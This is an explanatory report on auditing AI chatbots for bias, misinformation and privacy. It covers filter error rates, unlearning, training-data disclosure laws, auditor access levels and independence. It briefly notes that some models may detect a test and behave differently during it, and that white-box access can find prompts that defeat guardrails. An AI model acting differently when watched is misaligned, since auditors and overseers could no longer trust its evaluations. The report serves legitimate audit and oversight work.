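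Choosing how strict a filter should be is partly a decision about who should bear its errors. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter that marks some cases as controversial. The filter's strict mode treats these cases as unsafe, and its loose mode treats them as safe. A health service might choose strict mode if a flag only adds a helpline number to the answer, and loose mode if a flag blocks the answer.

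### Who gets flagged

The errors affect some groups more than others. Stranisci and colleagues also tested three filters of the kind used to check a chatbot's requests and answers. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of sentences mentioning transgender people, compared with 21.5% for cisgender people, and 30.1% of sentences mentioning women, compared with 19.4% for men. The other two filters also flagged sentences mentioning transgender people and women more often. However, the sentences came from the same pre-flagged sample and differed in more than the group they mentioned. Some were advertisements for sex work, for example, which may mention women more often. Testing pairs of sentences that differ only in the group mentioned would show how much of the gap is due to the filter.

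Two linguistics students reviewed text that guardrails had flagged and said they would keep 91.3% of it. The researchers deliberately included many cases on which the filters disagreed, and asked the students whether to remove text from a collection, so this figure is not a false-alarm rate for chatbots.

*Not Safe for All* (2026) used a better control to study how filters for image generators handle dialect. It compared rewriting a request in a dialect with adding a similar number of typing errors. The errors made almost no difference, while some dialects changed the results substantially. Indian English had little effect, so the filters were not simply reacting to any departure from standard English.

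Language can matter even more. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested filters on conversations about subjects such as health and law, in English and ten African languages. They scored each filter by F1, which combines the share of violations it catches with the share of its flags that are right, on a scale from 0 to 100. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 97 in English and 78 when both the policy and the conversation were in an African language. The larger version fell from 95 to 52. When only the conversation was translated and the policy stayed in English, the smaller version scored 85 and the larger 81. A deployer in Kenya might therefore get better protection in Swahili by writing the policy in English. The researchers used machine translation and discarded the worst results, but remaining translation errors may explain part of the drop.

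Filters also have problems in well-resourced languages. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of an expert meeting, mentions findings that they flag too much content in German.

### Citations and personal-data filters

A product that uses retrieval looks up documents for the model to answer from, and usually links to them. This is the main guardrail against outdated answers, and it can help with invented ones, as it did in Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case. But a chatbot that searches can also pick up false claims, and the sources it links to may not support its answer. Dong and colleagues describe TruLens, a tool that uses another model to check whether an answer matches the retrieved text. This check suits a hospital chatbot that draws on the hospital's own leaflets, but it helps less on the open web, where an answer can match its source and still be false.

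Personal-data filters find names, addresses and similar details and replace them with labels. A company can run one on training text, users' messages or stored conversations. OpenAI (2026) released a free one called Privacy Filter in April 2026. On its main benchmark, the filter found 98% of the personal text, and 94% of what it marked was correct. On medical and legal questions, these figures fell to 79.5% and 41.4%. The second figure is low partly because that test counts only details about the person asking, while the filter also marks other people's. But missing a fifth of the personal text in a patient's record would be serious. Both figures rose to 96% after further training on a tenth of the test's training examples, so a hospital should adapt such a filter to its own records before relying on it.

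Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the same filter on 32 datasets. It averaged an F1 of 78 on email addresses but only 40 on people's names. It scored just 4 on Farsi names and 3 on Ukrainian names, although OpenAI had found that it caught 86% of personal text in Arabic and 89% in Russian, which use similar scripts. The kinds of text tested probably explain much of the difference. OpenAI used invented examples of private details, while Uppala's Farsi and Ukrainian texts were encyclopaedic or news writing, in which many names belong to public figures whom the filter is designed to ignore. But the filter scored 40 on English names in the same kind of text, so language seems to matter too.

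### Unlearning

The most reliable way to remove something from a model is to delete it from the training data and retrain, but this is expensive. Unlearning methods instead adjust the trained model until it stops producing the unwanted material, while trying to preserve everything else.

Suppose a woman asks a company to remove her medical history from a model. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe two ways this can fail: under-forgetting, where the facts come back when someone words the question differently, and over-forgetting, where the model loses unrelated knowledge. They argue that existing tests are unreliable for both failures because the tests try too few wordings and check too little of what the model should still know.

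Other studies found both failures. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) applied seven standard measures of forgetting to three families of models, and found that models could pass while still doing well on closely related material. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) found substantial losses of related knowledge that standard benchmarks missed. The woman could therefore end up with a model that still connects her with her clinic but answers her questions about her illness less well.

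Unlearned material may also return without anyone trying to recover it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) cites research in which quantisation, a common way of compressing a model so that it needs fewer computing resources, restored knowledge that the model had supposedly unlearned. The paper proposes examining the model's internals as well as its answers, since good behaviour alone may not prove that unlearning worked. An auditor without access to the internals should at least test the compressed version that people use.

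### What an audit of guardrails should report

An audit should report misses and false alarms together, because a company can easily improve one at the expense of the other. To compare filters fairly, an auditor can set them all to the same false-alarm rate and measure how much each one catches. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compares personal-data filters this way, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on a collection of real chats. Showing that a filter's rate is below 0.1% would take a large sample, about 3,000 harmless requests with no false alarms.

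To measure misses, an auditor needs to test requests that the product should refuse, and more of them than the 15 in *RefusalBench*. A model that refused all 15 could still miss as many as a fifth of similar requests. The auditor should report both error rates for each language, dialect and group, using paired requests where possible, because an average can hide poor results in Hausa when results in English are good.

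The auditor should also record a date and version number for every result, because a guardrail can disappear, as Copilot's did in 2023. The auditor should repeat the tests after any change to the model, the filter or the written policy, and include material from earlier stages of training. Borkar and colleagues found 177 cases in which a model revealed an email address only after further training on other text, so an audit that tested only for the newest data would have missed them. When they removed text containing similar names from that later training, the model revealed only 10 of the addresses.

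## Why are models trained on public data hard to audit?

Large language models learn largely from text that anyone could once read online, but outsiders can seldom find out which text a particular model learned from. A program called a crawler copies pages from the web. The company then discards pages that look like spam, removes duplicates and may train the model on a trusted source several times. It also adds text that was never public, such as licensed archives, conversations with users and synthetic data (text written by other AI models). Each choice changes what the model learns, and companies seldom publish the details.

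An auditor can't rebuild a model's training data by visiting the same websites, because the sites' owners have since edited or deleted pages. Whole datasets can disappear too. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the example of Books3, a public dataset that went offline after a copyright complaint.

Even the company that trained a model may lack a full record of its training data. California's legislature has been considering a bill, AB 412, that would make developers identify the copyrighted works in their training data. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues that this information often does not exist and that developers can't realistically obtain it. This objection is stronger for identifying individual authors than for identifying websites, since a crawler needs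 an address to fetch each page and the company could keep that address.

### Trillions of words

Even with complete access, no one could read all the data. OLMo 3 32B's public training data contains 6 trillion tokens, or very roughly 4.5 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 34,000 years to finish.

An auditor can read a random sample instead, which works well for common features, such as the share of text in each language, but badly for rare ones. African American English makes up only 0.007% of documents in some major datasets, so a sample of 10,000 has about an even chance of containing none. If one document in a million included a patient's medical details, a collection of 6 billion would hold about 6,000 such documents, but a sample of 10,000 would contain none of them 99% of the time.

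A search program can check every document, but the auditor has to know what to look for. Email addresses and phone numbers have recognisable formats, but other personal data appears in ordinary sentences. A local newspaper might report that the owner of a named bakery is raising money for her cancer treatment, and no fixed pattern would find that. An email address's format also doesn't show whether it is a company's public contact address or a private one. A language model could look for such details, but even one that caught 98% of 100 million passages containing personal data would miss 2 million.

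### When the test is in the training data

Researchers publish test questions so that others can repeat their work, and crawlers copy the questions along with everything else. A model may therefore have seen the questions, and often the answers, before anyone tests it. Researchers call this contamination. If c is the share of questions whose answers the model has memorised, and s is its accuracy on questions it has never seen, then:

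score = c + (1 − c) × s

A model that gets 60% of unseen questions right and has memorised the answers to 30% of the test will score 72%. It will score higher than a better model that gets 68% right without having seen any of the questions.

If the training data is public, an auditor can search it for the published test questions, although reworded or translated copies are easy to miss. If the data isn't public, membership inference is too unreliable to settle whether it included a particular question. The auditor can instead write new questions of the same kind and compare the model's scores on the two sets. With 500 questions in each set, a drop from 72% on the published questions to 60% on the new ones would have a margin of error of about 6 points, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. However, the new questions might happen to be harder. To check, the auditor could give both sets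 to a model trained before the test was published, which should score about the same on both if they are equally hard.

Contamination affects tests of bias and misinformation as well as tests of general ability. A model that has memorised the answers to the bias benchmark BBQ could score very well and still treat job applicants unequally. NewsGuard's method largely avoids this problem because its staff choose false claims that are currently spreading. The secret tests that Treder and colleagues propose would also avoid it, but only while the questions stay secret.

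Using a secret test can expose its questions to future training. OpenAI states in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it may train on conversations with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to users' privacy settings. An auditor who types secret questions into a consumer chatbot should therefore opt out of training first. Test questions could also leak through synthetic data. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to write training text for GPT-6 Astra, and an older model that has memorised a test question could reproduce it in text for a newer one. A search of the original web pages would not find that copy.

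### Tracing an answer to its source

If a model's training data is public, an auditor can look for the origin of the model's output by searching the data for matching passages, as Barmina and colleagues did with OLMo 3. For a closed model, an auditor can only search today's web and cannot tell whether a matching page was in the training data.

Exact matching still often cannot show where a model's output came from. A stock phrase may appear in thousands of documents, and a match with one of them does not show that the model learned it there. A false claim may not match the wording of any of its sources. The idea that coughing stops a heart attack, which GPT-3 repeated, could have come from hundreds of posts in different words. Decisions are even harder to trace, because when a model answers "no" to a job applicant, the auditor can search only for that word, which appears almost everywhere.

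To find the cause of a suspicious answer, researchers have to change the training data and retrain the model, as Borkar and colleagues did to study leaked email addresses. Doing this for every suspicious answer from a large model would be impractical.

An auditor with open data could also count how often occupations appear with "he" or "she", or compare the text before and after filtering to see whose writing the company removed. These checks could suggest why a model has a stereotype, but they would not show that it discriminates, because associations inside a model predict its decisions poorly. Open data is therefore most useful for auditing privacy and contamination, where the auditor is looking for particular text, and less useful for explaining bias.

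### What the EU makes companies publish

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including open models, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format for this summary, which covers data from every stage of training but not documents that a deployed model only looks up to answer a question.

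The summary has to describe public datasets, licensed and other private data, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. For text, the provider ticks one of three size ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is ten thousand times the bottom. The provider does not have to disclose how much each source contributed.

The provider must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data used for that type of content. A company that used 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets could therefore leave a dataset of 300 billion tokens unnamed and describe it only in general terms.

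The template requires a company to list the top 10% of the domain names (such as example.com) it crawled itself, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. Such a list would probably include a large newspaper but might well omit a small patient forum. It also excludes websites whose content the company obtained through a ready-made collection such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The European Commission recommends that companies tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped an unlisted domain, but this is voluntary.

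The Commission says it doesn't require more detail because the Act asks for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed, and because it also has to protect trade secrets. Its AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the template correctly, and can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It will not check whether a company used a particular work. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out that rightsholders still have to prove in court that a company used their work.

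### What companies have published

The duty began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, both companies published only very brief descriptions of the training data, with far less detail than the template requires.

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for public summaries of training content for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). They found four, all from smaller developers, and a similar document from Microsoft, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By August 7, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab, where two of the three researchers work, had found 39. By early December, the lab's tracker, *GPAI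 Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models whose required summaries the lab could not find. The prospect of fines probably explains much of the increase. The European Commission has sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory step under the AI Act, according to MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

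Providers have published more summaries, but without much more detail. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most of those using Common Crawl did not give the version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. Some summaries were worded so that it was unclear whether a company had taken a step at all. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may" use a method to filter illegal content.

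OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra has the same weaknesses. OpenAI names Common Crawl without a version and lists kinds of website, such as "legal and government resources", instead of the domain names requested in the template. It reports using processes to reduce personal information but doesn't give any measure of how well they worked. It also answers "no" to the question of whether it trained on data from users' interactions with the AI model, then explains that it may use interactions with ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI may mean that nobody had used GPT-6 Astra before its training, but a user who reads only the first answer could easily misunderstand it.

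Unclear dates also make audits harder, because an auditor writing fresh test questions needs to know when data collection ended. OpenAI states that "some data" dates from no later than August 6, 2026, which leaves the cutoff for the rest unclear. It says the crawling took place from approximately March 2013 to May 2026, although OpenAI was founded in 2015. The earlier material may come from someone else's crawl, but OpenAI doesn't explain this in its summary.

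Blankvoort and colleagues grade the summaries on transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find and understand it). They check up to 242 details and average the results, giving the important ones more weight. GPT-6 Astra gets C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's recent models mostly get C and D+. The Swiss model Apertus gets A and A+, which shows that a developer can complete the template properly.

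A company can get a high grade even if outsiders can't inspect its data. Blankvoort and colleagues gave the image company Bria AI an A for usefulness, partly because it trained only on licensed data. The template requires very little information about licensed data, so an auditor would learn less about Bria's data than the grade suggests. Maynard, in *EU AI Act Training Transparency*, considers the summaries most valuable when compared with each other. Comparison helps to show which companies disclose least, but it can't supply details that none of them provide.

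### California's law and the case against it

California's AB 2013 has required similar disclosures since January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022, with exceptions for uses such as national security. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve required topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether the data contains personal information or copyrighted material. The law has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably rely on its unfair competition law to enforce it.

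OpenAI responded with one disclosure for all its systems, which groups the data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships and users. It dates the start of data collection to around 2018, five years later than the EU summary for GPT-6 Astra does. The two documents may cover different things, but neither gives an auditor enough information to explain the gap.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general in December 2025 over the state's training data disclosure law. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's claim that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI also argues that the law is too vague and violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak. According to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), California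 replies that the law requires companies to disclose ordinary facts about a product, which help consumers choose between models. It adds that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28. One of its judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Lawfare expects the decision to influence how courts treat other AI transparency laws.

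### Is the industry becoming more open?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by Xiong, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But some companies also disclosed less. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for its main Llama 4 model. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI dropped from the top two in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Companies scored poorly on training data in every edition.

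The index predates most of the EU summaries, so a new edition might show some improvement. A good score doesn't guarantee compliance with a particular law. The AI Accountability Lab could not find EU summaries for four of IBM's Granite models.

### Could an auditor use these disclosures?

Suppose an auditor of the hospital chatbot from the earlier example wants to know whether its model was trained on posts from a patient forum, and why the chatbot gives worse advice to people who write in African American English. The table compares what the two laws require the model's provider to publish.

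| What the auditor needs | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the forum was a source | Only if it is among the largest domains the company crawled itself | Sources or owners of datasets, at a high level |
| Whether the data includes personal information | No general yes-or-no question | A statement that it does or does not |
| How the company filtered the data | Measures against illegal content and respect for copyright opt-outs | Whether and why it cleaned or processed the data |
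| How much text is in each dialect | Languages, and demographic details if readily available | No specific topic |

Disclosing whether the data includes personal information and which languages it contains would not give auditors the information they need. Almost any large collection of web pages includes personal information, and a list of languages would show English without separating its dialects. The European Commission hopes that the training data summaries will help companies building on a model assess the diversity of its data and reduce discrimination, but the summaries would need to be much more detailed for that.

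Companies' disclosures about their training data can still help an auditor decide what to test. If a company trains on users' conversations, the auditor should check whether the model leaks them. If it names Common Crawl and gives the version, the auditor can use passages from that archive in an extraction test, though the company may have filtered some of them out. A precise final date for the data would help the auditor judge whether test questions could have been in it. Companies could easily provide the version and the date, and neither would reveal much to competitors.

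### Secrecy and confidential access

Companies have commercial reasons to disclose little about their training data. Hedfeld argues that a firm that publishes its data and methods makes them easier to imitate and may attract scrutiny from regulators. xAI told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. The Law Society of Ireland warns that the EU's training data summaries may also expose providers to lawsuits. This risk is a poor argument for secrecy, since the EU introduced the summaries partly to help people enforce their rights.

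Campaigners reject the claim that all this information belongs to the companies. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* objects that xAI treats personal data and copyrighted works it obtained from others as its own trade secrets. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that the public needs more information about systems that increasingly shape what people read online.

The trade-secret argument is a weak reason to withhold whether the data includes personal information. It seems strongest for the exact mixture of sources and the rules for filtering them, which a company may have spent a lot of money refining. Public disclosure rules are therefore unlikely ever to cover the mixture and the filters in enough detail, even though an auditor would need them most to investigate bias.

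Hedfeld proposes a compromise called partially open governance, which gives the public, auditors and others different access to different parts of a system. For training data, this could mean that an auditor searches the full collection on the company's computers, under a duty of confidentiality, and takes away counts instead of text. The auditor could look for the patient forum, estimate how much African American English the filters removed, and check random samples for personal details. Chinese rules already expect companies to do this last check themselves. The company's recipe and the personal information in the data would stay private.

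An auditor who checks for contamination by typing secret test questions into the company's computers would reveal them to the company. The auditor could run the test first, search for the questions afterwards, and then write new ones for the next audit.

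## What access and independence does an auditor need?

An auditor might ask a company for access to a model's training data, its weights, the probabilities behind its answers, internal documents and records of what users typed. Most outsiders get none of these and can only ask the model questions. Whether that is enough depends on the harm being audited and on how far the auditor is willing to take the company's word.

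*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only ask the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the model's weights and intermediate calculations and fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples). Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, including code, documents, training data and internal test results.

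Other researchers define grey-box access differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts some fine-tuning as grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to a product's logs and standing instructions, but not to the inside of the model. A hospital that licenses a chatbot usually has this second kind of access. An audit report should list what the auditor could see and do, because "grey-box" alone could refer to either definition.

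| Access | Bias | Misinformation | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | Gaps between groups in the cases tested | Share of wrong answers to the questions asked | That the model reveals a detail, but not that it never will |
| Internal scores and fine-tuning | Gaps that one-word answers hide | Whether a little more training removes refusals of disinformation | How likely a memorised passage is to appear, and whether more training brings it out |
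| Weights | Whether the model's calculations distinguish between groups | Possibly, whether the model treats a claim as false internally | Whether "unlearned" details are still there |
| Documents, staff and logs | Decisions about real people | What users ask, and how often the answers are wrong | What the company collects, keeps and trains on |

An auditor checking for bias and misinformation probably learns more from logs than from model weights, because logs show what happened to users. Privacy audits need the deepest access, because a model can contain personal data that has not yet appeared in its output.

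### Are questions alone enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only query a model and read its outputs can't audit it rigorously. A model can receive so many different inputs that the auditor has to guess which ones matter, and will miss unusual failures. The auditor also can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the test can correct the answers to it without fixing anything else. Asking the model to explain its decisions doesn't help much, because the explanations often don't match how it reached them.

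As an example of what internal access could add, they describe an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to users' politics. With questions alone, the auditor can only collect examples in which it does not pander. With access to the model's calculations, the auditor can train a small program to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the program fails, the calculations probably don't contain that information, so the model can't act on it. This test would work less well for race or dialect. A model has to process a name or a dialect to read the text at all, so the program would usually succeed, but its success would not show that the model uses the information in its decisions.

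The auditor who blogs as mathbabe replied point by point in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), arguing that an audit should establish whether a system harms people and that the engineers who repair it can work out why. In mathbabe's view, an auditor who also did repairs would have a reason to find only the faults that are easy to fix. Mathbabe also argues that a hiring tool's inner reasoning does not matter if the tool consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

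This reply is persuasive for bias, particularly because associations inside a model predict its decisions poorly. But mathbabe audits with all the historical data available, to see how a system treated actual people. Casper and colleagues would count at least some of that data as outside-the-box access, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The reply is also weaker for privacy, where a harm can remain hidden until someone finds the right prompt. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle position. It treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because such access provides direct evidence about the system, and discusses when an auditor needs more.

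A few evaluators have gained deeper access, but mostly to study harms other than bias, misinformation and privacy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that as of December 2025 most outside evaluators still had only black-box access and rarely if ever saw training data or the inside of a model. The evaluations that did use non-public information concentrated on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception by models. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* likewise lists biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming as key areas for independent evaluation. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) says companies are becoming more restrictive about their data and model designs as competition grows.

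### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so readers can see how much an auditor checked and how much the auditor accepted on the company's word. They stress that their cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What a good result supports | Estimated cost |
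|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on and off, and a few internal documents | No glaring problems, if the company's statements are true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, and staff in several departments | The company's tests and procedures hold up where the auditor sampled them | $1 million or more |
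| 3: high | Several years | Weights, training data, and any process or decision | No major concealment or corner-cutting | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Everything in level 3, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | The finding holds even if the company tries to deceive the auditor | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, an auditor might report that, in three weeks, it found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor would rerun some of the company's own tests and check that the model examined is the one the public uses. These checks can expose a company that published only its best results, but not one that is hiding a whole system. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all of the most capable models and level 2 soon for the most advanced companies. They considered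 level 3 very difficult at the time and level 4 infeasible.

The scheme covers safety and security claims by companies that develop the most advanced models. It treats large-scale disinformation as misuse and leaks of users' data as failures of information security. It also covers harmful errors, but Brundage and colleagues exclude incidents without very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book on machine learning. Many wrong answers would probably be excluded individually, even if a chatbot gave thousands of them a day. The listed risks do not include bias. The scheme also leaves out companies that only deploy other companies' models, which would exclude most employers and hospitals.

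The levels rank how well an auditor can rule out mistakes and deception by the company, not how good the tests are, so a level 3 audit that relied on the BBQ benchmark would still provide little evidence about hiring decisions. A good paired test can also cost far less than a level 1 audit, as Young and Matthews showed.

The idea of stating what the auditor took on trust still applies. An auditor of a hiring tool might accept the employer's selection rates without checking them. A stronger audit would recalculate the rates from individual records and confirm which version of the tool made the decisions. The strongest would also check that the employer had not left any applicants out of the records. All three audits could report an impact ratio of 0.9, but the stronger audits would be better evidence for that figure.

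### Why a finding may not last

The model an auditor is testing may be replaced before the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues report that companies change models during evaluations, and that they sometimes substitute a weaker or compressed version when demand is high, without telling anyone. A company can also change a chatbot's behaviour without changing the model, by altering its standing instructions, filters, search sources or rules for choosing between models.

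Outside testers may not receive the finished model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of an Anthropic model. Anthropic then compared outside testers' initial findings with its own investigations of the snapshots and the final versions.

An auditor who asks each question only once before and once after a model update could mistake random variation in the answers for an effect of the update. Repeating a fixed set of questions throughout the audit would help separate the two. Brundage and colleagues mention an early tool, stampr-AI, that monitors developer interfaces for changes in a model's "fingerprint".

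The developer interface can also differ from the product, which was Anthropic's objection to the test of voting answers. Within one product, two people may get different answers because the chatbot uses their earlier conversations. An auditor who opens a new account sees only what a new user sees, but could recruit volunteers with long chat histories to ask the same questions from their own accounts. Some models may also detect a test and behave differently during it.

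Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, note that researchers need continued access to an unchanging version of a model. This would let others repeat a result, but users would move on to newer versions, so auditors need to test those as well.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding should be labelled with the version and settings it applies to, and should expire when these change materially. There is not yet an agreed definition of a material change. For bias and misinformation, an auditor could avoid much of the disagreement over this by rerunning a short automated test after every update and repeating the full audit only if the results change.

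### What 3,000 clean answers prove

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 3,000 questions and finds no failures. If p is the true failure rate, the chance of this result is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

Suppose an auditor tests 3,000 randomly selected chatbot answers and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be about 5%. The auditor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but not that it is zero. If the chatbot gives 100 million answers a day, the result is compatible with up to 100,000 failures daily.

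As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible failure rate after n trials without a failure is 3/n. To show that the chatbot fails no more than 100 times a day, the auditor would need about 3 million trials without a failure. Companies often limit how quickly outsiders can send questions, and at ten a minute the trials would take almost seven months. A single failure among the original 3,000 answers would raise the highest plausible rate to about 1 in 630, or 158,000 failures a day.

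Even these figures hold only if the questions are independent and resemble what users ask. For example, 3,000 questions in standard English would provide little evidence about how the model responds to users who write in Hausa. Casper and colleagues note more generally that, without further assumptions, no finite number of questions can guarantee how a black-box system will behave.

Deeper access can reduce the number of trials an auditor needs. With token probabilities, an auditor can measure how likely a model is to output a memorised address without running thousands of trials. With the weights, an auditor can use the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that make it fail. This helps to find prompts that defeat a guardrail, but it is less useful for finding wrong voting deadlines, which come up in response to ordinary questions. To find those, the auditor could check the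 answers in a sample of real conversations.

### Who chooses, pays and publishes

An auditor with full access may still hesitate to report bad news to the company that pays for the work. Brundage and colleagues want fees that do not depend on the result, but recognise that this isn't enough, since an auditor may hope to be hired again. They cite the Enron and Wirecard accounting scandals as examples of what can happen when auditors depend heavily on a few large clients.

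Financial auditors often consider their independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of their annual fees. A firm that audited only AI developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below 15%, and only a few companies make the most advanced models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require a waiting period for people who move between audit firms and the companies they audit.

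Free access can also create dependence. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens. This lets it do work it might otherwise struggle to afford, but an evaluator that loses a company's goodwill could lose access to its next model. Pre-release access was still voluntary in May 2026, according to Apollo Research (2026), another evaluator. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers engage outside assessors "where appropriate", at the times and depths most likely to be informative, so in effect the company decides when and how closely an auditor may look.

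Someone other than the audited company could pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues discuss insurers, funds run by regulators, an industry levy and payments by business customers, but don't choose between them because there is little evidence on which works best. Insurers have a reason to want accurate results because they lose money when an audit misses a risk. Insurer funding suits discrimination claims and data breaches better than misinformation, since a voter who misses a deadline because a chatbot misinformed them will seldom make a claim. For such harms, a levy or a public fund seems better.

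An auditor's independence depends on who controls what the public reads, as well as on who pays. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of Anthropic's arrangements, evaluators may publish independently, but only after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted the text. A company has good reasons to remove a working method of attack, but it could also remove an embarrassing result. METR once read an unredacted Anthropic risk assessment, so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar check for every audit, in which the auditor confirms that a public summary is fair and an arbitrator settles disputes.

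A company's internal audit team has the access it needs, but it also has a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues do not count such teams as independent, and they cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning about excessive self-certification. Internal tests are still useful, since only the developer can do things like plant secrets in the training data before training begins. An outside auditor could choose the secrets, keep a sealed list and check the results afterwards.

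Competitors can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. They have the necessary skill and little reason to flatter a rival, but they also benefit if the public trusts the industry.

*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding outside testing, amid questions about both the science and the evaluators' independence. California requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they manage risks, but *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) concludes that the state still has to strengthen its supply of evaluators. The expansion in testing may not help much with bias, misinformation or privacy. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) quotes the head of Apollo Research, who no longer considers public release the important barrier for harm, and reports that some evaluators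 want to test models during training. Testing during training makes sense for a model that might be dangerous inside the company. However, unequal decisions and wrong answers mostly harm people after release, so an auditor of those harms needs access to the product in use.

### Protection for uninvited testers

Researchers who test a chatbot without an invitation do not depend on the company for money, but they may break its rules. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. Some researchers had lost their accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Others feared lawsuits or chose safer topics.

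A researcher can normally ask about voting deadlines or submit paired résumés without breaking any rule. Researchers are more likely to be suspended for requesting cancer disinformation, as Menz and colleagues did, or for trying to extract personal data.

Longpre and colleagues ask companies to commit to two "safe harbours" for researchers. A company offering the legal safe harbour would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its policy for reporting flaws. The technical safe harbour would commit it to not suspending their accounts for the research. Companies could stop ordinary abusers from claiming the same protection by letting universities or non-profits decide who qualifies, or by reviewing suspensions through a transparent appeal. Researchers would have duties in return, which the Knight First Amendment Institute summarises as preserving privacy and preventing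 harm.

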